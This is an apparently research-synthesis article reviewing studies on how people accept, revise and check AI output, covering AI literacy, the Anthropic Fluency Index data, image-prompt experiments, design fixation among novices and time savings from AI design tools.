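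The other problem is that Ren's figures are inconsistent. Ren reports that these students' answers matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time. But ChatGPT got 66.3% of the questions right, and the students got 72.4% right despite accepting most of its errors. To score that high, they must have agreed with ChatGPT on at least 80% of the questions. The comparison with perceived influence depends on the 59% figure, and an inconsistency this large is a reason to be careful with Ren's other results too.

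### Does knowing about AI help?

Someone can be skilled with AI and still know nothing about the task, like a programmer who can't design a flyer. It would be useful to know whether *AI literacy* (understanding what AI can do and where it fails) protects such people from accepting its errors.

Ren's results suggest that people might rely on AI slightly more when the decision is unfamiliar to them. The table shows roughly how the 62.4% acceptance rate would change for a student one standard deviation higher on each measure.

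| Student one standard deviation higher in | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy | about 57% |
| Familiarity with similar tasks | about 60% (chance could explain the difference) |
| Past use of AI | about 67% |

The estimates for AI literacy and task familiarity are too close together to show that one protects people more than the other. People who had used AI more in the past accepted more errors, so using AI often doesn't mean knowing when to doubt it. Similarly, in Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, more frequent users of AI followed its advice slightly more closely (r = 0.16).

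Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, although they scored no higher than anyone else. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

Both findings can be true. Ren asked students whether they could evaluate AI output and detect unsupported claims, skills that are closer to checking than knowledge of how the technology works is. Fernandes and colleagues used a separate set of questions about judging AI critically. Answers to these were more weakly linked to overestimation, and in the first study the link could be due to chance. A person might also reject more of an AI's errors than others do and still overestimate their own final score.

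Both studies measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. People who overrate themselves on a questionnaire may well also overestimate their test scores, which could produce the correlation that Fernandes and colleagues found even if knowledge of AI had no effect. A test of AI knowledge would be a better measure.

Training is a more direct way to test whether AI literacy helps. According to Sánchez, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians who had received AI literacy training. Training may still reduce the number of errors people accept. To measure that, researchers would need to train a random half of a group and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

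## Does going back and forth with the AI lead people to check it?

People who ask a chatbot for changes question its answers more often than people who don't, but most of them show no sign of checking. When people use a chatbot to produce a document or a program, they ask for more changes but check less. Revising can still improve the result, especially when people can see how far it is from what they want.

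### Revising, checking and reusing

*Iteration* can mean several things. A parent who asks a chatbot for a school fair flyer and then asks for a blue background is *revising*. The parent is *checking* if they compare the date on the flyer with the school calendar, and *reusing* the chatbot if they return a week later for help with a letter to the council.

A survey of regular chatbot users suggests that asking for revisions and checking answers are partly separate habits. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students. About 75% agreed that they often ask a chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer, and 67% agreed that they double-check its information before acting on it. People who asked for revisions more often were more satisfied with chatbots (r = 0.48), while the link between checking and satisfaction was much weaker (r = 0.21). People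 who trusted chatbots more did not report checking them any less (r = 0.01).

Pyae combined four habits into a single score: revising, checking, correcting the chatbot and approving its actions. The score's reliability of 0.68 implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between any two habits, so people who reported one tended to report the others, with many exceptions. The data are self-reported, with one question per habit, and few people like to admit that they don't double-check.

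People who go back to an AI's answer aren't necessarily checking it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers logged the clicks, scrolling and key presses of 77 people as they did three tasks with a chatbot that had plausible false information planted in its answers. People who accepted a lot of the false information often went back to the chatbot's responses throughout the task. They may have been copying from them or using them as the standard for their own work.

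### Revision and questioning in Claude conversations

The largest dataset on this is the *AI Fluency Index* from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. One of these, revision, appeared in 85.7% of the conversations. Anthropic defines revision as building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on.

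The other behaviours were more common in conversations with revision, as these figures from Anthropic show.

| What the user did | With revision | Without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Explained the goal | 54.5% | 30.9% |
| Gave examples of what they wanted | 44.4% | 21.8% |
| Specified a format | 32.4% | 16.1% |

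Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations with revision as in those without it. Still, about 82% of conversations with revision, or about 70% of the whole sample, contained no such questioning. Users checked facts even less often, in 8.7% of all conversations and at most about 10% of those with revision.

Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges, so the 85.7% doesn't measure how many people go beyond a first output. Someone who asks for a flyer, copies it and closes the window does not appear in the data. If half of all chats ended after one answer, the share of all chats with revision would be about 43%. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who uses Claude all day can count many times.

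The difference in questioning may largely reflect the length of the conversations. If every follow-up message had a 3.2% chance of questioning the AI's reasoning, a conversation with one follow-up would include questioning 3.2% of the time, and a conversation with six would include it 17.7% of the time (1 − 0.968⁶). So if conversations with revision had about six times as many follow-ups, their length could explain the whole difference, even if revising didn't make people more critical. Anthropic does not report a comparison between conversations of equal length.

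The labels can also overlap. A user who tells Claude that a total looks wrong and asks it to try again has questioned the answer and requested a revision in the same message.

Conversation length is a less convincing explanation for some of the other differences. People usually explain their goal at the start, however long the conversation runs, yet they did this much more often in conversations with revision. People who revised may have cared more about the result or brought harder tasks, and either could lead someone to both revise and question the AI's answers. Anthropic advises people to treat the first response as a starting point but acknowledges that its data are correlational. Someone who sends more messages because of this advice won't necessarily check the answers more carefully.

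Like Biswas and Lin's records, Anthropic's data doesn't show checks people make outside the chat. One participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots regularly, described reading the chatbot's answer and then going "somewhere else to verify it". Another put the same question to several chatbots and compared the results. Such checks may partly explain why two-thirds of the people in Pyae's survey said they double-check, while few conversations in Anthropic's data contain a fact-check. Survey respondents may also have overstated how much they check, and someone who usually double-checks may not do it in every conversation.

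### More changes, less checking

People worked differently in the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced what Anthropic calls an *artifact*, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

| What the user did | With an artifact | Without an artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Explained the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
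| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |

Some differences don't match the percentages exactly because of rounding. The drops look small in percentage points because all three kinds of checking were already uncommon. In relative terms, fact-checking was about 40% less common when Claude produced an artifact, and questioning about 20%.

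Here, conversations with more revision contained less questioning of the AI. If people questioned the AI more only because they had more chances to, these conversations should have contained more questioning. This result is therefore better evidence that people can revise without checking than the comparison between conversations with and without revision.

Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished. A well-designed flyer can look ready to print even if the date is wrong. But facts matter less in some of these tasks, such as choosing the layout of a web page, so less fact-checking may be appropriate. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because Anthropic did not measure whether the artifacts contained mistakes.

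People may also have tested the artifacts by using them. Someone who runs a program, gets an error message and pastes it into the chat has checked the output, although the conversation may show only a request for a fix. This kind of test can be weak when the user doesn't understand the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) refers to an old habit among non-professional programmers of adjusting code they don't fully understand until its output looks right. For example, if a treasurer's script for adding up a fair's takings skips the last row of the spreadsheet, the total may still look plausible. The treasurer could ask for five changes to the script without noticing the error.

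### Ten attempts to copy a picture

An experiment from December 2023 shows how much people can gain from revising when checking is easy. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), people had 25 minutes to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. The picture stayed on the screen next to their attempts. They had to submit at least ten *prompts* (written instructions to the AI), each containing the full description because the generator had no memory of earlier prompts. Everyone earned $4, and people whose best image was among the top 20% earned another $8.

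The researchers randomly assigned people to use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another AI rewrote their prompts. They didn't tell people about the rewriting. They analysed the first ten prompts from each of 1,893 people. To score a prompt, they generated ten images from it and used software to measure how closely the images matched the target on average.

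The images became more similar to the target over successive attempts. People using DALL-E 3 did better than those using DALL-E 2 from the first attempt through the tenth, scoring 0.0164 higher on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this difference grew over the attempts. Nobody knew which generator they had, so the difference in prompts must have come from the images they saw.

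To find out how much the changed prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. Scores rose by 0.0084, about half of the total difference. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored another 0.0079 higher on the same generator. The better generator and the changed prompts therefore seem to have contributed about equally, although the estimate for the prompts is imprecise (p = 0.024). The DALL-E 3 prompts, which were longer, gave no reliable benefit on DALL-E 2, apparently because it couldn't use the extra detail.

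Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. The AI often added details that weren't in the target or changed what the person had meant. Revision by an AI can therefore make the result worse when the AI lacks information about the person's goal. The comparison is imperfect because the system also altered 59% of the prompts in the version meant to leave them unchanged, though it usually changed them less.

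These gains depended on people being able to check every attempt at a glance. If the target showed a red basket and the image showed a blue one, they knew what to change. A tenant who asks a chatbot to redraft a letter about a deposit has no correct letter to compare it with, so ten drafts may improve the tone but leave a legal mistake in place. Feedback can also help people notice errors. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they were given both feedback and a bonus.

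The experiment also can't show when people would choose to stop, because they had to make at least ten attempts to get paid. Participants submitted an average of about 12 prompts each (calculated before most exclusions), so they typically did little more than the minimum. The time limit may have stopped some of them from continuing.

### When is it sensible to stop?

Jahani and colleagues use a simple formula for the value of more effort:

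quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here, θ is how capable the AI is, s is how skilled the user is at writing prompts, and x is the effort the user puts into writing and revising them. Perfect quality is 1, and each extra unit of effort improves quality less than the one before. If a unit of effort is worthwhile only when it improves quality by at least k, people should stop once more effort would add less than that. Quality at that point is 1 − k/(θs), which is always below 1, so the best choice in this model is to stop at a version that is good enough but not perfect.

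The table shows the result when k is 0.1 (the numbers are only an illustration).

| AI capability × user skill (θs) | Effort worth making (x) | Quality at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 3.7 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 89% |

Jahani and colleagues say that a more capable AI makes it worthwhile to put in more effort. But in their formula, this holds only until the quality at which people should stop reaches about 63%. Beyond that, people should put in less effort as the AI improves, because a small amount already achieves most of the possible quality. People who revise less as chatbots improve may therefore be choosing sensibly.

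But the formula assumes that people can judge how good the result is. A non-expert may stop at a draft that looks better than it is, or keep changing the colours when the only remaining problem is a wrong date.

### Three designers and a shirt with sensors

Revisions can also make work worse, as examples from a small study of clothing with built-in electronics show. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design*, asked three designers to place four bending sensors on a tight shirt so that a computer could track the wearer's shoulder. A test subject did a set of movements in each version of the shirt, and the researchers measured how far the computer's estimates of the shoulder's angles were from the angles they had extracted from video.

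Each designer first made a design and revised it alone, up to twice. They then did the same with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, starting from a design the model had made by combining five of its own proposals. The designers gave written feedback, and the AI suggested the new positions. The table shows the average error, so lower is better.

| Designer | Method | First design | After one revision | After two revisions |
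|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8 years' experience | Alone | 15.6° | 6.5° | 6.3° |
| A | With AI | 10.9° | 12.8° | stopped |
| B, 4 years | Alone | 14.8° | 7.8° | 5.8° |
| B | With AI | 10.9° | 7.8° | 10.2° |
| C, 2 years | Alone | 19.2° | 10.1° | 13.0° |
| C | With AI | 10.9° | 8.2° | 6.9° |

The AI's first design was better than any of the three designers' first attempts, but after one round of testing and revising alone, all three had beaten it. Someone who compared only the first designs would have concluded that the AI was better at the task.

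Three of the 11 revisions made the design worse, including two of the five that the designers made with AI. The designers measured every version, so they could see this and go back to an earlier one. Without the measurements, designer B might have kept the AI's second revision, whose error was more than two degrees larger than the first's. People who revise a flyer or an essay rarely get a measurement of each draft, so they may assume the latest version is the best.

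Liu and colleagues emphasise that the least experienced designer gained the most from working with the AI. Designer C's best result improved from 10.1° alone to 6.9° with AI, while A and B did better alone. This merits further research, but three designers are too few to show that experience made the difference. All three worked alone first, so C may have benefited from practice. The researchers also tested each version only once, on one person, and the same layout might give a somewhat different error if tested again.

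They also suggest that small changes work better than complete redesigns, based on comparing A, who asked the AI to move all four sensors at once, with C, who asked for smaller adjustments. Small changes do make it easier to tell what helped. But only one designer used each approach, so any difference in results could be due to the designer instead. None of the three was a true non-expert, since even C had two years of experience.

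### Using the tool again after seeing its mistakes

People deciding whether to reuse an AI can learn from its earlier mistakes only if they notice them. Mistakes were easy to notice in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, because people saw a summary of the tool's successes and failures before bidding. Their average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five.

Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the errors occurred on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, and the researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. But on a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly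 more than errors on hard ones did.

People may have taken the pattern into account even though their average bids were similar. Someone who saw the tool fail only on complex diagrams could sensibly bid more for simple ones and less for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. People also saw no results from their own prompts until the end, so the experiment can't show how they would react to mistakes in their own work. Outside an experiment, many mistakes go unnoticed. The SUV buyers in Spatharioti and colleagues' study rated their search tool as reliable after it had misled many of them, so they would have had little reason to avoid it next time.

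### One use leads to another

Using AI can also make people more likely to use it again, even when it saves no time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies of very simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or finding another word for "enjoy".

In the study of repeated use, researchers randomly assigned most of the 592 participants to do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone, and gave the rest a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started alone used it about as often as the questionnaire group. This suggests that starting with the chatbot increased later use, and that starting alone did not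 reduce it.

People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people misjudge the time it saves. The evidence for this is weaker because people answered the question after the last two tasks, so some may have chosen the chatbot out of habit and then justified the choice by saying it was quick. One participant said they used it "because I was already using the chatbot".

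Another study gives better evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves. Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how long tasks would take. They also randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without AI, and 307 people were in both samples.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
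| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their speed without AI well, but expected to be about twice as fast with AI as they were. Writing the prompt took much of the time, 48.7 seconds on average. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were about 10 seconds slower than people without it. But they found the work less demanding, so someone who cares more about effort than speed could still reasonably choose AI.

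Yu and colleagues describe a risk of growing overreliance, but they measured how often people used AI and how efficient it was. They excluded very few final answers as wrong or poor, 2.3% from people with AI and 4.7% from people working alone. More than 81% of the chats consisted of a single exchange, which was reasonable for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. The study doesn't show whether the habit lasts beyond a single session or carries over to harder tasks, where a first answer is more likely to be wrong.

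People who keep using a chatbot for months seem to revise more. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were more likely to work on a result with Claude over several rounds and less likely to hand over the whole task. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points when comparing people doing the same kind of task.

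Long-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but early users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before they could count as long-term users. More revision over the months doesn't necessarily mean more checking. In the experiments by Ren and by Colombatto and colleagues, people who had used AI more followed its advice slightly more closely or accepted more of its errors. Claude judged whether each conversation in Anthropic's data had succeeded, so a conversation could count as a success if a parent left happy with a flyer that had the wrong date.

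## What happens to design work when novices build on early AI output?

Novices who design with AI often produce work that judges find more original, and in some experiments the work also suits its purpose better. But they may stay close to what the AI shows them first. It isn't clear how much this harms the finished design, because most of the experiments compare people with and without AI and don't measure how much of the first output people keep.

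When people with access to AI produce worse designs, overreliance is only one possible explanation. A parent making a flyer with an image generator can include pictures they couldn't draw, but may also spend half the evening writing prompts. If the flyer turns out badly, the parent may have accepted a poor first image or run out of time to proofread. To show overreliance, researchers would need to know what people kept and whether they could have done better by checking or revising it.

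### From many ideas to one

Designers usually come up with a range of ideas and then choose one to refine. Psychologists call generating many ideas *divergent thinking* and narrowing them down to one *convergent thinking*. Someone making a flyer might consider a map of the stalls, a photo of last year's cakes and a drawing of a bouncy castle, then pick the map and work on its colours and wording. In practice, people alternate between searching and refining. But refining the map won't help much if the designer never thought of using the photo and it would have made a far better flyer.

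*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiments on *design fixation*, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Some people saw an example solution before they started and others didn't. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example made designs that were more like it.

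An image generator can narrow the search in a similar way at three points:

- **The prompt.** People tend to describe what they already have in mind, so a parent may just type "school fair flyer".
- **The picture.** The generator may respond with something typical, such as balloons and bunting.
- **The designer's reading of it.** The parent may start choosing between red and blue balloons, and never ask whether the flyer needs balloons at all.

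A polished image may make fixation worse because it looks finished and leaves little to the imagination. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which rough or partly hidden examples caused less fixation, but their own study did not vary how polished the images were.

There is also a good argument that AI should reduce fixation. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues point out that a generator can quickly show combinations people wouldn't think of, such as a flying tiger with butterfly wings. They also expect people to be less attached to an image that took ten seconds to make than to a sketch that took an hour.

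### Sketching a character for a chatbot

In May 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested how AI output affects early design ideas. They gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. All had some visual design experience, but few had worked in the industry. Everyone saw an example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches.

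The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to work without aid, 20 to use Google's image search and 20 to use the image generator Midjourney. All 60 drew their ideas by hand. Two raters then counted the features each sketch shared with the example and sorted the 277 sketches into 83 kinds. A sketch's originality score was the share of other participants who had not drawn anything of the same kind.

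The averages below come from converting the estimates in the researchers' statistical models, so they are approximate.

| Average | No aid | Image search | AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the example (of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Kinds of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The evidence is strong that people who used AI copied more features from the example than people without any aid. But people who used image search copied nearly as many as the AI group, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Looking at pictures of any kind may therefore be enough to cause this much fixation.

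The other differences are less certain. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimate a 76% probability that AI reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. They are more confident that it reduced originality (97%), but describe the effect as negligible. They conclude that people with AI had fewer and less varied ideas than people with image search, but by their own estimates, people with image search made the fewest sketches and the fewest kinds of sketches.

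People with AI probably drew less because writing prompts and waiting for Midjourney's images left them less time to draw. Once the researchers accounted for time spent sketching, they found no sign that AI reduced the number of sketches.

The experiment also can't show whether copying made the sketches worse, because nobody rated their quality. Some of the copied features may have been good choices, since a friendly character probably needs eyes and a mouth.

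### The prompt, the picture and the sketch

People in the AI group wrote 117 prompts as they developed their sketches, with an average length of only 3.5 words. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a word from the written brief, such as "kind" or "caring", or a reference to robots like the one in the example. One person typed "kind loving caring robot".

Midjourney produced four images for each prompt, and 44% of the images showed humanoid robots similar to the example. When the images shared more features with the example, the next sketch tended to as well (a correlation of 0.56). One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

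This is direct evidence of how closely people followed the AI's images, which most design experiments lack, but it doesn't prove that the images caused the similarity. Someone who was already thinking about robots would probably have asked for robots and drawn robots anyway. To test whether the images influenced the sketches, researchers could show people images that didn't match their prompts and see whether their sketches changed.

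People could also move away from the example and then get stuck on an AI image. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then drew three more sketches that looked much like Midjourney's pictures. These sketches got low fixation scores because they had little in common with the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. Their main score therefore misses some copying of AI images, which is the kind that matters most here.

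Other people used the images to explore. One started with prompts such as "dragon", later drew a robot based on Einstein, and ended with an abstract design that looked nothing like the example. People therefore searched both narrowly and widely with the same tool, though these are single cases that the researchers chose as illustrations.

### AI at the idea stage and the execution stage

Hou and colleagues studied whole designs rather than early sketches and found clear benefits for novices. In their first experiment, 192 students worked in two stages, first on ideas and then on a finished design.

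The task was to design a poster promoting a small rural county in southeast China. Of the students, 84 studied design, and the other 108, who served as novices, studied subjects such as marketing.

The researchers randomly gave students the image generator Stable Diffusion for the idea stage, the execution stage, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from both stages from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance to the purpose, and visual complexity. Students spent about 10 minutes on ideas and 27 on execution, but could take longer.

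When students used AI at the idea stage, their drafts scored 76% higher on novelty and 97% higher on complexity, but only 24% higher on relevance. Novices and design students gained about equally. Part of the gain may come from comparing AI images with rough drafts, since a detailed image can look more developed even when the idea behind it is no better.

Comparing the final posters is fairer. Adding the researchers' estimates for the two stages shows roughly how many points, on the 7-point scale, separated these posters from those of similar students who worked without AI.

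| When students had AI | Novices: novelty | Novices: relevance | Design students: novelty | Design students: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea stage only | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Execution stage only | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both stages | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Novices did better whenever they had AI, and their posters became both more relevant and more novel. The table doesn't show which differences are larger than chance would produce, but Hou and colleagues report that AI improved the final designs overall.

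There is little sign that novices got stuck on early AI images and so improved their drafts less in the second stage. Novices who had AI only for the idea stage improved their drafts by about as much as novices who never had it. Novices also tried more ideas when they had AI for the idea stage (2.3 on average, compared with 1.6), although in both cases they kept only about one.

This result conflicts with the chatbot experiment less than it seems to. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave everyone 20 minutes and counted hand-drawn sketches, so time spent on prompts reduced the count. Students making posters could take longer, and those who had AI for the idea stage spent about four to eight extra minutes on it. The studies also measured different things. A judge may find a poster novel even if it closely resembles the first image its maker saw or a poster someone else made with the same tool.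 Hou and colleagues did not measure either kind of similarity.

### Why experienced designers gained less from AI at the execution stage

Design students who had AI only for the execution stage took about 13 minutes longer than those without it, and their work did not improve reliably. Novices with AI improved their drafts more than novices without it and took no longer. However, the difference between novices' and design students' gains was statistically significant only for complexity, so novices' apparent advantage in novelty and relevance could be due to chance.

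Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 professional designers, who made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area. This time they used Midjourney V6.1, a much better image generator. Professionals again produced more novel and more relevant drafts with AI at the idea stage. At the execution stage, using AI did not reliably improve their work and took them almost 15 minutes longer.

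The researchers blame *expertise fixation*, sticking to familiar methods even when a better one is available. Their main evidence is that professionals with AI at the execution stage made an average of 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 for those without it. Professionals also said that this way of working differed more from their usual routine.

Someone who notices faults in an AI image has to revise it more. If a designer spends ten minutes fixing a distorted hand, the extra revisions are a sign of appropriate reliance rather than fixation. Hou and colleagues counted how many elements people added or edited, but we can't tell from those counts whether someone was correcting a fault or struggling with an unfamiliar tool. They also didn't report how much of the AI's first image remained in the final design. Their experiments are strong evidence about the effects of access to AI, but only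 indirect evidence about what happens when people accept its early output.

### More creative, but no more useful

In Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, the benefits were more one-sided.

 

Thirty-six people, mostly students and recent graduates with some design experience, made social media advertisements for a university research group called the Digital Youth Lab. Each person had 25 minutes to work with ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E 3, and another 25 minutes without AI, using any software they liked. In the AI session, they could also use other tools to correct the AI's images. Half did the AI session first.

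Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all 105 eligible advertisements, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of the raters knew which advertisements involved AI. The table shows the estimated difference that AI made to each rating.

| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (chance could explain it) | +0.45 |
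| Useful | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Represents the organisation well | −0.19 (chance could explain it) | not asked |

To rate usefulness, clients predicted how well each advertisement would perform, and volunteers said whether they would click on it. AI made almost no difference to either answer. The margins of error were about 0.3 for clients and 0.2 for volunteers, so Fu and colleagues probably didn't miss a gain in usefulness as large as the gain in creativity. However, they did not run the advertisements, and people may not click as they predict.

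The researchers treat weirdness as a measure of how unconventional a design is, but it may also reflect plain faults. Clients complained about illegible text, crowded layouts and, in one case, a disturbing-looking adult's hand on a child. They also praised the bright colours and the variety of children shown. An advertisement can be both eye-catching and hard to read, which would help explain why higher creativity ratings did not come with higher usefulness ratings.

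The experiment by Fu and colleagues measured the effect of using AI, not of accepting its early output. They did not track which faults were in the AI's first image, which ones people tried to fix, or which ones people introduced themselves. Illegible text looks like overreliance, because a designer can usually see it and replace it, but people also make crowded layouts without AI.

When the 36 participants picked their own best design, 17 chose one they had made with AI and 19 chose one they had made without it, so they don't seem to have been overly impressed by the AI's images.

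AI improved the relevance of novices' work in Hou and colleagues' poster experiment but did not improve usefulness in Fu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues' participants all had some graphic design experience and could use familiar software when working without AI, so they had less to gain. The ratings also measured different qualities, since a poster can fit its purpose well without making anyone want to click on it. Even in the poster experiment, AI increased the novelty of early drafts much more than their relevance.

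### Students who copied ChatGPT's concepts

In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) come closer to observing people accept early output. They studied 35 second-year students of user experience design, who had two weeks to develop ideas for shared spaces, such as a place where citizens and developers could meet. Each student developed three concepts without generative AI and then three with ChatGPT 3.5.

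In the chat records, most students asked for a detailed concept, often by pasting in their assignment question. Eight students copied and pasted ideas with few changes. One realised this only when looking back at the work, and said, "I think I just took that idea." Another found it "a little tricky" not to use ideas that were already fairly good. In interviews, three students struggled to explain important parts of concepts they had submitted.

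Two experienced designers, who didn't know which concepts involved ChatGPT, rated them for originality, clarity and how well they addressed the problem. Their ratings did not differ reliably between concepts made with and without ChatGPT. The median rating for each student's concepts was 3.37 out of 5 without ChatGPT and 3.29 with it. A small difference could have gone unnoticed with only 35 students.

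This result doesn't show that copying was harmless. Krajcer and colleagues compared all the concepts made with ChatGPT to all those made without it, and did not report separate ratings for the copied ones. The copied concepts might have been worse and the other ChatGPT concepts better, leaving the average unchanged. The raters also mainly judged the written descriptions, which ChatGPT may have made clearer. A student who can't explain a concept may have trouble developing it later, even if the description reads well.

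### Does AI make novices less confident?

In Krajcer and colleagues' study, students' median confidence that they had found creative ideas fell from 4 to 3 on a 5-point scale after they used ChatGPT. They also reported less energy and stimulation, and rated their concepts as less useful. Sixteen students described feeling less pride in the ideas or less ownership of them.

The order of the tasks could explain much of this. Everyone worked without AI first, so they had already developed three concepts for the same assignment before using ChatGPT. They may have been tired or have used up their favourite ideas. Fu and colleagues varied the order and found no reliable change in people's confidence, which makes this explanation more likely. Krajcer and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a fixed order, which they chose so that ideas from ChatGPT would not influence the work done without it.

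They also hypothesize that low confidence and reliance on AI could reinforce each other. A student who doubts their own ideas might ask ChatGPT for more of them, get less practice, and end up with more doubts. A two-week study can't show whether this cycle happens.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, found a related drop in confidence. They asked 36 students from various subjects to sketch a research laboratory building. Each student designed alone for 30 minutes, then had 30 minutes to revise the design using either images from DALL-E 3 or examples from ArchDaily, a website that shows real buildings.

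Students who used AI became slightly less confident in their general creativity, while those who looked at real buildings became slightly more confident. This difference was only just statistically significant. The groups did not differ reliably in their confidence in the work they had just done.

### A benefit for novices that rests on unreliable ratings

Eight judges in Xiao and colleagues' study rated the drawings for clarity, detail and how well they communicated the design. After revision, the drawings averaged 2.90 out of 5 when students used AI and 2.79 when they used examples of real buildings, a difference that chance could explain. But among students whose first drawings had scored in the lower half, those who used AI got higher ratings than those who used the examples. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a possible benefit for novices.

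The judges agreed too little for this to be convincing. Their agreement was 0.157 for the first drawings and 0.208 for the revised ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the average ratings are essentially noise. The researchers used the first ratings to decide who counted as a novice. If scores follow a bell curve, ratings this unreliable would put a student in the correct half only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

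The groups were also small, with roughly nine students in each, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Xiao and colleagues call it exploratory and advise caution. Even a reliable benefit would not show that novices gain from building on early AI output, because these students already had their own designs before they saw any AI images. The study measured access to AI during revision, not how much students copied from the AI's images.

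Researchers could randomly assign novices either to sketch before using AI or to start with AI. If early AI images narrow the range of ideas novices consider, the group that sketched first should end up with more varied designs.

### Time saved on product design

AI can also help people who aren't designers make routine changes more quickly. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of Figma Make, a tool that creates and edits app designs from written instructions. They work for Figma, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

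The trial included 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but usually don't design them. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand. Everyone tried to make the same three changes to a social media app: turning a light screen dark, adding a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and making a comment panel open when someone clicked an icon.

Among people who finished the tasks, those with the AI tool took about 20% less time. Product managers saved the most time, mainly on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant. All these figures exclude people who didn't finish, so if the tool affected who finished, the groups with and without it would not be fully comparable.

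Nobody with design expertise rated the quality of the results. Participants rated their own work, and a moderator compared each design with a picture of the intended result before stopping the clock. This comparison showed that participants had made the requested change, but not that the design was good or would work well in a real app.

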